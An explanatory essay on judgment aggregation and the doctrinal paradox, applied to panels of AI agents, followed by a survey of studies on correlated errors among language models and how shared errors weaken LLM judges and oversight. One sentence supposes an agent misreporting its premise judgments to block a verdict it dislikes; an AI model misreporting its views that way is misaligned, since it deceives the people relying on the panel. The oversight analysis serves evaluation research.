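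The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager devised the example for courts with several judges. In *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, Mongin (2012) separates two problems in it. The doctrinal paradox is that the two procedures give different verdicts, so a court has to choose between them. The discursive dilemma is that the majority's judgments cannot all be true, whichever of them we call premises. A panel that drafted a document by majority vote on each sentence could assert that the contract was valid, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable.

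Judgment aggregation is the study of how to combine opinions on logically connected questions. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) presents it as a way for artificial agents to reach a consensus, for example when they merge conflicting information from several websites.

### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They consider a group of two or more members who judge a list of propositions. The list includes P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q". Each member's judgments have three properties:

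- They are complete: for every proposition on the list, the member accepts either it or its negation.
- They are consistent: the member never accepts both a proposition and its negation.
- They are deductively closed: the member accepts every proposition on the list that follows logically from the ones it accepts.

An aggregation rule takes everyone's judgments and returns the group's judgments. List and Pettit ask for a rule that meets three conditions:

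- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of complete, consistent and deductively closed individual judgments.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members trade their sets of judgments with one another, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

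The theorem is that no rule meeting these conditions always gives the group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters matters, so if two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or neither. In the table above, P, Q and "not both" each have two supporters. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none of them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, although it has declined to accept P. The same argument covers any larger odd group, because we can add members in pairs, one accepting both premises and one rejecting both, and each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions. In an even group, if half the members accept "P and Q" and half reject it, the group must accept both that proposition and its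 negation, or neither.

Giving up only anonymity doesn't help much. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, reports a later result by Pauly and van Hees that the remaining conditions allow only dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one fixed member's judgments. Mongin questions systematicity and prefers a weaker condition, which still requires the group to judge each proposition separately but lets it use different rules for different propositions. Even this condition leads to impossibility results on many lists of propositions. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) studies similar impossibilities for statements about what is necessary or possible.

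A group therefore has to give something up. List and Pettit go through the options:

| Condition given up | What the group does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Relies on its members' opinions lining up | Nothing guarantees that they will |
| Anonymity | Lets one member decide | The other members' votes add no evidence |
| Systematicity | Votes on the premises and derives the rest | It may overrule most or all members on the conclusion |
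| Completeness | Accepts only what a large supermajority accepts | Many questions stay open |
| Consistency or deductive closure | Keeps every majority judgment | Its judgments conflict, openly or in what they imply |

Opinions line up if we can arrange the members in a row so that, for every proposition, all who accept it stand on one side of all who reject it. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle member on everything, so its judgments are consistent. Agents A, B and C cannot be arranged this way.

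A supermajority rule prevents inconsistent verdicts for a different reason. Any three groups that each contain more than two thirds of the members share at least one member. If one group accepted P, another accepted Q, and the third accepted "not both P and Q", the shared member would hold all three, which no consistent member does. But under this rule a panel of three agents would need unanimity to accept anything.

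The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, and List considers this kind of escape the most promising. The group must agree on which propositions are the premises, and that choice can change the verdict. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, describe a group that must judge "(A or B) and (C or D)". Majorities reject each of A, B, C and D, but majorities accept "A or B" and "C or D" because different members believe different parts. A vote on the four propositions therefore rejects the whole statement, while a vote on the two halves accepts it. The longer the chain of reasoning, the more steps the group could choose to vote on. Members can also misreport their opinions. If agent C wants to prevent a finding of liability, it can pretend to reject Q.

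Distance-based rules choose the consistent set of judgments that has the fewest total disagreements with the members' judgments, without singling out premises. In the contract case, the opinions of A, B and C tie.

All of this concerns whether the group's judgments are coherent, not which procedure finds the truth. A dictator with consistent but false opinions satisfies every demand for rationality. We can infer from the majority's inconsistency in the table only that at least one of its three judgments is false. We need assumptions about how competent the agents are to say which one is probably false.

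### Which procedure is right more often

Bovens and Rabinowicz supply such assumptions in their full analysis, *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006). In their example, a university department should give a candidate tenure only if the candidate is good at both teaching (P) and research (Q). Each premise is true with probability *q*, independently of the other. Each of *n* voters (*n* is odd) judges each premise correctly with probability *p*, and all these judgments are independent once the truth is known.

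Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that a majority is right when each voter is right with probability *x*, as given by Condorcet's theorem, and let *M* = *m*(*p*) be the probability that the majority is right about one premise. If both premises are true, the premise-based procedure must get both right. If only one is true, it fails only by getting the false one wrong and the true one right. If neither is true, it fails only by getting both wrong. Its overall accuracy is therefore

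$$q^2M^2 + 2q(1-q)\,[1-M(1-M)] + (1-q)^2\,[1-(1-M)^2]$$

In the conclusion-based procedure, each voter combines the premises alone, and the majority comes afterwards. Its accuracy is

$$q^2\,m(p^2) + 2q(1-q)\,m\big(1-p(1-p)\big) + (1-q)^2\,m\big(1-(1-p)^2\big)$$

If voters are right 60% of the time on each premise, and each premise is equally likely to be true or false, *M* is 64.8% for 3 voters and 97.9% for 101.

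| Premises that are true | Share of cases | Premise-based, 3 voters | Conclusion-based, 3 voters | Premise-based, 101 voters | Conclusion-based, 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 42.0% | 29.5% | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| One | 50% | 77.2% | 85.5% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Neither | 25% | 87.6% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |
| All cases | 100% | 71.0% | 73.4% | 97.9% | 75.0% |

With 3 voters the conclusion-based procedure is slightly better, and with 101 it is much worse. The difference comes entirely from the cases where the procedures disagree. *The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) shows that the premise-based procedure accepts the conclusion whenever the conclusion-based one does, so they disagree only when the premise-based procedure accepts the conclusion and the conclusion-based one rejects it. With 3 voters, this happens only in the pattern of the contract table, which comes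 up 8.6% of the time. Each premise then has a margin of one vote and is 60% likely to be true, so both are true with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and rejecting the conclusion is better. If the voters were 80% accurate, the same pattern would make the conclusion 64% likely, and accepting it would be better. The accuracy above which accepting is better is √0.5, or about 70.7%.

In a group of 101, the margins are larger. If the candidate deserves tenure, about 61 voters will approve the teaching and about 61 the research, and given either result, the odds that the premise is true are about 5,000 to 1. But only about 36 voters will approve both, so a majority votes against tenure. Adding voters makes this mistake more likely as long as each voter is less than 70.7% accurate on each premise. The required accuracy rises with the number of premises. If a conclusion needs ten independent premises,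 each voter must be more than 93.3% accurate on each one before a large group will reliably accept a true conclusion by majority vote on verdicts.

These percentages make the conclusion-based procedure look better than it is. Only a quarter of candidates deserve tenure, so someone who rejected everyone without reading a file would be right 75% of the time. That is as good as 101 voters using the conclusion-based procedure and better than 3 voters using either one. A "no" from the 101 voters is almost worthless as evidence, because the candidate's chance of deserving tenure stays at 25%.

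Part of the problem is the majority requirement. About 36 of the 101 voters approve a deserving candidate, compared with about 24 when only one premise is true and 16 when neither is, so the number of approvals still helps distinguish deserving candidates from others. Granting tenure at 32 approvals instead of 51 would make the verdict right more than 93% of the time. But choosing the threshold requires knowing how competent the voters are, and the competence of AI agents is often in doubt.

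Alabert and Farré compare two error rates, the chance of accepting a false conclusion and the chance of rejecting a true one, so the rarity of deserving cases doesn't affect their comparison. When both errors count equally, the premise-based procedure is better at every group size and every competence between 50% and 100%. With our three voters, it rejects 58.0% of deserving candidates and accepts 19.3% of undeserving ones, while the conclusion-based procedure rejects 70.5% and accepts 12.0%. A user who mainly wants to avoid false acceptances may still prefer the conclusion-based procedure.

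### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A voter can correctly reject a candidate while being wrong about both the candidate's research and teaching. Suppose the candidate is a good researcher and a poor teacher. A voter who believes the reverse will still vote "no", and that vote counts as correct in the table above.

Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore calculate how often each procedure reaches the right verdict for the right reasons. The premise-based procedure does so when each premise gets a correct majority, which has probability *M*². The conclusion-based procedure does so when a majority of voters are each right about both premises, which has probability *m*(*p*²). The premise-based procedure can't do worse on this measure, because if most voters are right about both premises, most are right about each.

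With three voters of 60% competence, the premise-based procedure is right for the right reasons 42.0% of the time and by luck another 29.0%. The conclusion-based procedure is right for the right reasons 29.5% of the time and by luck another 43.9%, so its small lead in overall accuracy comes entirely from luck. Luck can contribute most when there are few voters, when they are not very competent and when the premises are seldom true. Bovens and Rabinowicz find the conclusion-based procedure more accurate under these same conditions.

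Whether this kind of luck matters depends on how the verdict is used. If the department only needs to decide whether to hire one candidate, the reasons behind a correct "no" don't matter. But mistaken reasons do harm if they lead the department to tell the candidate to improve the wrong thing. *DiscernBench* (2026) makes the related point that evaluations of language-model agents should examine how intermediate judgments enter a group's decision as well as whether the final answer is correct.

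### Shared errors about a premise

Bovens and Rabinowicz assume that voters err independently on each premise, but agents trained on the same text may not. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes shared error with a hidden variable that is either on or off. When the variable is on, many agents become more likely to give the same wrong answer.

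This idea also applies to a single premise. Suppose that every agent misjudges P in the same 10% of cases, perhaps because they all retrieve the same false document. Apart from this shared error, each agent in a very large panel judges each premise independently and is right 80% of the time. Each premise is again true half the time. Without the shared error, both procedures would almost always be right, since 80% is above the 70.7% threshold. With it, both are right 95% of the time, and adding more agents would not raise that figure.

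The loss is 5% instead of 10% because a mistake about P changes the verdict only if Q is true. If Q is false, the conclusion is false whatever the agents believe about P. If separate false documents about P and Q each misled everyone in 10% of cases, the limit would fall to 90.5%. If a single source misled the agents about both premises at once in 10% of cases, the limit would be 95% again, because two mistakes can cancel each other in the verdict.

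Voting on premises doesn't remove these errors, but it can make them easier to find. Suppose P is false and Q is true, and the document leads every agent to accept P. About 80% of the agents will accept the conclusion, and that vote looks normal. A vote on the premises would show 100% for P and about 80% for Q. The unanimity on P is a reason to check the document, although an easy premise would also produce a unanimous vote.

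The method in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* merges duplicate lines of reasoning and then examines the points where the agents diverge. This stops ten copies of one bad argument from outvoting a good one. The method can't detect a false premise that every agent accepts, because the agents don't diverge on it.

### Unanimity for conflicting reasons

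The procedures can conflict even when every agent gives the same verdict. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, imagines three judges who must award damages if and only if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and thereby caused the harm. Each judge rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. All three would refuse damages, but each premise has a two-to-one majority, so the premise-based procedure results in an award.

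The reverse of this case shows how strong unanimity is as evidence. Suppose three agents review a program with three modules. The conclusion that the program has a bug is true if there is a bug in the first module (P), the second (Q) or the third (R). Each premise is true half the time, independently of the others, and each agent judges each module correctly 80% of the time. All three agents report that the program has a bug.

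Suppose first that someone sees only these verdicts. The program has a bug in seven of the eight equally likely combinations, so before anyone votes the probability of a bug is 87.5%, or odds of 7 to 1. An agent reports a bug unless it clears all three modules. If the program has no bug, the agent clears all three with probability 0.8³ = 51.2%, so it wrongly reports a bug 48.8% of the time.

| Modules with a bug | One agent reports a bug | All three agents do |
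|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8% | 11.6% |
| 1 | 87.2% | 66.3% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 90.7% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 97.6% |

Averaged over the seven combinations with a bug, the chance of three positive reports is 81.2%. The likelihood ratio is 81.2/11.6 ≈ 7, which raises the odds to about 49 to 1. The verdicts alone therefore make it 98% likely that the program has a bug.

Now suppose that the agents' reasons are these:

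| | Bug in module 1 (P) | Bug in module 2 (Q) | Bug in module 3 (R) | Program has a bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Agent B | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent C | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Each premise has one vote for it and two against. One "yes" cancels one "no", and the remaining "no" leaves each premise with a probability of 20%. All three premises are false with probability 0.8³ = 51.2%, so the agents' judgments on the premises lower the probability of a bug from 87.5% to 48.8%. These judgments are therefore evidence against a bug, although the unanimous verdict alone looked like strong evidence for one.

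Both calculations are correct for the information they use. The 98% figure averages over all the reasons that could have led to three positive reports, and in nearly every such case at least two agents blame the same module. The pattern in the table occurs in only about one unanimous report in 236. If a real panel produced this pattern often, that would suggest its agents are less competent than the calculation assumes or make different kinds of mistakes.

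By the same arithmetic, damages in Nehring's court are 51.2% likely to be due, although all three judges refuse them. In his three-premise case, a voting rule could respect both the reasons and the unanimous verdict by requiring more than two thirds of the votes on each premise. If all three premises passed, at least one judge must have accepted them all. Nehring proves that this fix does not work in general. If a decision requires at least *L* of *K* premises, where *K* is four or more and *L* is neither 1 nor *K*, every rule that aggregates votes on each premise separately will sometimes overturn a unanimous verdict, unless it is a dictatorship.

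Nehring also gives an example with probabilities. An investment pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, so it is worthwhile if their joint probability exceeds 10%. One partner puts the events at 90% and 10%, and the other at 10% and 90%, so both get a joint probability of 9% and decline. If they average their estimates for each event, they get 50% for each and a joint probability of 25%, so they should invest. If they take geometric means instead, they get 30% for each and a joint probability of 9%, so they should decline.

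Which result is more accurate depends on where the estimates came from. If each event started with a 50% chance and the partners had separate evidence, their evidence on each event cancels out, and 25% is right. If they read the same evidence and one of them interprets it badly, there is no particular reason to think either average is correct.

Overruling a unanimous verdict makes most sense when agents have different specialities. *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that giving members authority over separate propositions can conflict with respect for unanimity. Suppose a legal agent is 90% accurate on P and no better than a coin toss on Q, while an engineering agent is 90% accurate on Q and no better than a coin toss on P. Each accepts the premise it understands and rejects the other, so both reject "P and Q". Yet with even prior odds and independent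 errors, "P and Q" is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% likely to be true.

### Spurious unanimity and agreement by different routes

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls agreement on a preference without agreement on the reasons for it "spurious unanimity". In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. One group wants it because they expect it to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The other group values that way of life and expects the bridge to leave it intact while adding a little convenience. Mongin argues that an outside body should not treat this unanimous wish as a reason to build the bridge. He doesn't conclude that the body should refuse to build it, since the conflicting reasons leave that question open.

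Another of Mongin's examples carries over directly to questions of fact, unlike the bridge case, which concerns what people want as well as what they believe. An urn holds nine black balls for every white one. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks each of them whether the total number of white balls drawn is probably even (zero or two) or odd (one). Because the other person's ball is probably black, someone who has drawn a black ball will say "even" and someone who has drawn a white ball will say "odd".

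If both say "odd", both must have drawn white balls, so the number is certainly even. The two people are honest, reason perfectly and agree, yet their shared answer is false. Each had only half of the evidence, and no common cause misled them. To interpret their verdicts correctly, the observer has to work out what each person drew. If they heard each other's answers, they would both change their minds, and the observer could then believe them.

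But agreement can be stronger evidence when the agents' reasons differ. Scientists have more confidence in a result when several unrelated methods support it. If one agent dates a manuscript from its ink, another from its handwriting and a third from an event it mentions, a fault in one method need not affect the others. Their agreement then counts as three nearly independent votes, whereas three agents that all rely on the same ink test may provide little more evidence than one.

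In the manuscript example, unlike the program example, the agents do not reject one another's reasons. The agent that studies the ink has no opinion about the handwriting. We can change the program example in the same way by letting each agent inspect only the module in which it reports a bug. No agent then votes against any premise, so each premise is 80% likely to be true. The probability that the program has no bugs is 0.2³ = 0.8%, so a bug is 99.2% likely, compared with 49% when the other agents had cleared each module.

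An explicit rejection can also be weak evidence. The 49% calculation assumes that agents are as reliable when they clear a module as when they blame it. Reviewers may instead miss most bugs but rarely report one that isn't there. Suppose an agent reports a bug in a faulty module 30% of the time and in a sound module 2% of the time. One report then multiplies the odds of a bug by 15, while each clearance multiplies them by only 0.7/0.98 ≈ 0.71. If each module gets one report and two clearances, the probability of a bug is about 88% for each module and about 99.8% for the program as a whole.

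So the same three verdicts, supported by the same three reasons, can leave the conclusion with a probability of 49% or of more than 99%. A panel can't distinguish these cases if it records only the reason each agent found decisive. It also has to ask every agent about every premise, allow "I did not check" as an answer, and know how often its agents reject true premises.

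## How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes that models made on two public leaderboards. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ranks models that anyone can download. Stanford University's HELM also covers commercial models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both use multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects.

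For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two wrong answers matched.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 4 |
| Matching answers when both err, average pair | 42.3% | 60% |
| Matching answers if models picked wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |

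Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than the random rate. One of Meta's Llama models and a version of it that can also read images gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both erred. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, did so 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A match that close suggests a common origin or a mistake in the records, but nobody has established either.

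Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. The errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation comes from the human ratings. If a human rated a résumé too low, both models' ratings seem too high, even if both are right.

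### Why raw agreement misleads

It would be simpler to count how often two models give the same answer, whether right or wrong. But accurate models agree on most questions just because they are usually right. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on questions with four options, err independently and spread their mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. They give the same answer on

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + \frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{3} \approx 81\%$$

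of questions. Two models that are each 60% accurate would agree on only 41% by the same formula. If those two in fact agree on 75%, they have a great deal in common beyond their accuracy, yet their raw agreement is lower than that of the first pair, which has nothing in common.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Their measure is

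$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. It is 0 for models that agree no more than chance predicts, and negative for models that agree less. The first pair above scores 0, and the second scores (0.75 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.57.

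Goel and colleagues also use the probability each model gives to every option, when available. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If one model gives 51% to the first of two options and the other gives it 49%, they count as nearly alike, even though their top answers differ.

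As a side effect of this refinement, the measure also rises with the models' confidence. For example, two identical models might put 60% probability on one option of every question, split the rest evenly among the other three, and have the right top answer 60% of the time. They would score only about 0.18. If they put all their probability on that same option instead, they would score 1, even though their top answers would be unchanged. Comparisons between less confident and more confident models are therefore safer with the version of the measure that uses only top answers.

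Kim and colleagues avoid the accuracy problem in another way, by taking only the questions both models got wrong and measuring how often the two gave the same wrong answer. But this rate doesn't show how often both models err, which also affects how strong their agreement is as evidence. Suppose two pairs of models are all 90% accurate. The first pair errs together on 1% of questions and always gives the same wrong answer there, so about 1.2% of its matching answers are wrong. The second pair errs together on 8% of questions and gives the same wrong answer on half of them, so about 4.3% of its matching answers are wrong, even though its rate is half the first pair's.

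*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two quantities into one measure. It has two models each answer a question five times, pairs every answer from one with every answer from the other, and discards the pairs in which both are right. The measure is the share of the remaining pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer.

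### Tempting options, hard questions and faulty answer keys

The random rate depends on the number of options. The 42% on Hugging Face is more striking than the 60% on HELM because it is more than three times its random rate, while the HELM figure is less than twice its own. But random choice among wrong options is an unrealistic baseline, because exam writers include options that look right. If every model chose the same tempting option in three quarters of its mistakes and split the rest evenly between the other two, any two models would match on 59% of their joint errors. Models could therefore match at about the HELM rate without any two being especially alike.

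Models choose some wrong options more often than others. In *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy, 34.4% of errors on the Arabic questions fell on options designed as near matches and 26.9% on unrelated ones. Some models also favour a particular answer letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options for 24 models and traced most of this effect to one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

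Researchers can allow for habits such as favoring a particular answer letter by shuffling one model's answers among the questions. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) did this with three models that answer questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after shuffling. Shuffling preserves each model's letter preferences, so they can't explain the difference, but it could still arise because some wrong options tempt both models.

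Models may choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting, and whether that should count as a shared error depends on what we want to know. A trick question misleads a user who relies on agreement just as badly as a falsehood that every model learned in training does. Someone who wants to know whether the models resemble each other needs to compare their answers with those of others who were given the same questions, ideally people.

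Differences in difficulty between questions distort the measures too. Suppose two models are always right on half the questions and 60% accurate on the other half. On the harder half, they err independently and spread their mistakes evenly over three wrong options. Their average accuracy is 80%. Over all the questions, their error correlation is 0.25, and Goel and colleagues' measure gives 0.15. Kim and colleagues' rate stays at one third, so difficulty alone doesn't affect it. It would rise if the hard questions were also the ones with tempting wrong options, which seems likely.

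Mistakes in the answer key are a more serious problem for accurate models. If the key is wrong and two models are right, the benchmark records the same mistake for both. Suppose 3% of the key's answers are wrong and the models again err independently, with their mistakes scattered over three wrong options.

| True accuracy of both models | Matching answers when the key marks both wrong |
|---|---|
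| 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 95% | 89% |

If the answer key had no errors, the rate would be 33% in every row. At 95% accuracy, the key is wrong on most of the questions that both models seem to get wrong.

An error rate of 3% in the answer key is plausible. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a statistical method for finding bad labels. Of the items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, as were 3% of the items it did not flag. In the test with images, all the models that gave a readable answer chose the same option, against the key, on 134 of 1,500 questions. People would need to recheck these questions to determine how many the models got wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* examined the six questions out of 198 on which all four models in a panel were marked wrong. On two of them, the models' answers were correct but in an unexpected format, and on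 a third, the models gave the right quantity in different units from the key.

### Whether better models share more errors

Kim and colleagues used regression to see which features of a pair of models are associated with matching errors. On Hugging Face, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of matching errors, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, having the same developer added 2.2 points. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where the regression gives a rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies and 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, the corresponding rise is from 40% to 45%.

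Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. They divided 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more alike, both on difficult exam questions in 14 subjects and on a set of reasoning tasks. The trend held when they used only each model's top answer, so rising confidence can't fully explain it.

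They then tested whether question difficulty explained the similarity. Similarity was about the same on easy and hard questions, with a slight rise on the hardest, which counts against difficulty as the main cause. Faulty answer keys remain a possible cause, since a mislabelled question will usually look like a very hard one. But many of these models were only 40–60% accurate, and at that level a few wrong labels make little difference. The same trend would be much harder to interpret for models that now get nearly everything right.

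Better models may also share mistakes because they have stopped making the easy ones. A weak model may choose almost any wrong option, while a strong one rules out the absurd options and errs only by choosing one that is nearly right. *ADAGE* found that more capable models had a stronger preference for these nearly right answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth than others. If this explanation is right, two models could improve separately and end up with the same remaining mistakes without becoming more alike in any deeper way. Their agreement on those questions would be just as misleading to a user.

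### Newer models and a test on Colombian law

The leaderboard data stop at models from early 2025. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without web access, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.2. Lawyers reviewed the questions, 305 of which were multiple choice with four options. Accuracy on these 305 ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%.

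On questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The chance rate to compare this with depends on what the 87% measures. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it is always 100% when only one model fails, and random choice would give 67% when two fail. The 87% would then be less far above chance than a comparison with the 60% on HELM suggests.

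The vote gives clearer evidence of shared error. The most popular answer among the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, whereas a majority would have been right about 98% of the time if models with these accuracies had erred independently. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, because the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. That is fair if one already knows which model is best, but a model picked at random would score 74.6% on average, about ten points below the vote. The vote also counted every model equally, regardless of accuracy.

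Manrique and colleagues found that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If fifteen agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't support their inference that the models collectively know the answers.

They found that models resemble others of similar ability more than others from the same company, but this finding should be read cautiously for a similar reason. They measured resemblance by raw agreement, and Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more often with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given the three models' accuracies, Opus would agree with Gemini on 79% of questions and with Sonnet on 71% even if the models' errors were independent.

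All 15 models got the same five questions wrong, and these shared errors seem to come largely from the questions themselves. One required a document that the prompt did not include, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a point that legal scholars dispute. In the other two, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", and the models chose something more concrete.

Other measurements from 2026 vary widely with the task and the models:

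- Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, with higher values among the most accurate commercial models, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two AI systems, one system looked significantly better only because the calculation ignored shared errors.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model.
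- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) gave ten leading models a deviation score on each of 62 tasks. In one group of models these scores had an average correlation of 0.90, or 0.84 after allowing for difficulty. For Claude and Gemini the correlation was only 0.12.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Some of this is unavoidable, because a surprising event puts every sensible forecast out in the same direction.

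These correlations are not directly comparable, because some are based on whether verdicts were right or wrong and others on the size of numerical errors. They do show that no single figure describes how alike language models are. The low correlation between Claude and Gemini also shows that two leading models do not necessarily make the same mistakes, at least on some tasks.

Two models can disagree on many questions and yet give the same answer unusually often when both are wrong. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that models with more than 60% accuracy still gave different answers to 16–38% of the questions on one of the benchmarks that Goel and colleagues used.

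*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* tested some of the newest systems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, on 46 science questions, and all four were wrong on the same six. Each model gave the shared wrong answers consistently, so repeated sampling would not have exposed them. But six questions are too few to establish a rate, and none of these results show whether the trend of 2025 continues in the strongest models of late 2026.

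### Why models err alike

The obvious explanation for shared errors is that developers train their models on much of the same text, but it is also the hardest to test because companies seldom publish their training data. If each company's own choice of text were the main cause, models from the same family should share more errors than models from different families. They do on the leaderboards, but only by a few points, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference. Most of the overlap therefore seems to come from something common to nearly all models, perhaps text that every company uses, or from the questions, perhaps because some wrong options look plausible.

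Similar post-training may also lead models to make the same mistakes. After a model has learned from general text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions, often on similar examples. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rises more steeply with accuracy among models that have had this training than among those that haven't. They also compared Falcon3 with Llama 3.1 and Mistral, all small models from different developers. On their measure of similarity, Falcon3 scored 0.04 with Llama and 0.02 with Mistral before instruction training, and 0.17 and 0.16 afterwards. But instruction training also makes models more confident, which by itself raises the score. The comparison is suggestive, but it can't separate the effect of confidence from that of similar training.

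Architecture seems to matter less. Goel and colleagues included a version of Falcon3 built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use. Before instruction training, the Mamba version was more similar to the transformer version (0.06) than to Llama or Mistral (0.01 to 0.02). The effect of architecture in Kim and colleagues' regression may also come largely from shared descent, since many models on Hugging Face are adaptations of the same base model.

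Experimental evidence suggests that models can inherit mistakes from other models' outputs. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers supplied by smaller ones, in 12 combinations and on 15 language tasks with two options each. They compared each student with a copy of the same model trained on the true answers. On test questions where the small supervisor was wrong and the copy was right, the student was wrong about 28% of the time, which with only two options means it gave the same answer as the supervisor. Where the supervisor and the copy were both right, the student was wrong only about 3% of the time. Some of the difference is chance, because training on a different half of the data changed about 10% of predictions anyway, but the rest suggests that mistakes passed from supervisor to student.

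This training also raised the students' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their supervisors' 79.2%. Students improved more on tasks where their mistakes had initially been less similar to the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues allowed for the gap in accuracy between the two models. Similarity depended mostly on the task rather than on the pair of models, so the result is partly a comparison between tasks that differ in other ways.

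Developers train models on text that other models wrote, but they rarely disclose which models or how much text, so it is unknown how much of the overlap on the leaderboards comes from this training.

Kim and colleagues mention similar internal representations as a possible mechanism. They cite one study that translated the numerical codes of one model into those of another, and a second that found similar activity at similar depths in different models. These findings would explain shared mistakes and shared right answers equally well. Nobody in this literature has changed a model's representations and checked whether its errors changed too.

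Several of these causes probably operate at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different type of automated judge. The paper lists three possible reasons, which its data cannot separate: reading the grading rules too literally, common training, and reluctance to award top marks.

### Effects on judging and hiring

A judge that shares a model's misconception will approve the resulting error. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this by using one model's answers as the key to mark the others. Suppose the judge answers 80% of questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60% correctly. Both are wrong on 15% of questions, and on 60% of those they give the same wrong answer. They are then both right on 55% of questions and share a wrong answer on another 9%, so the judge puts the weaker model's accuracy at 64%. In the leaderboard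 data, judges tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated stronger models, because a judge marks a right answer wrong when its own answer is wrong.

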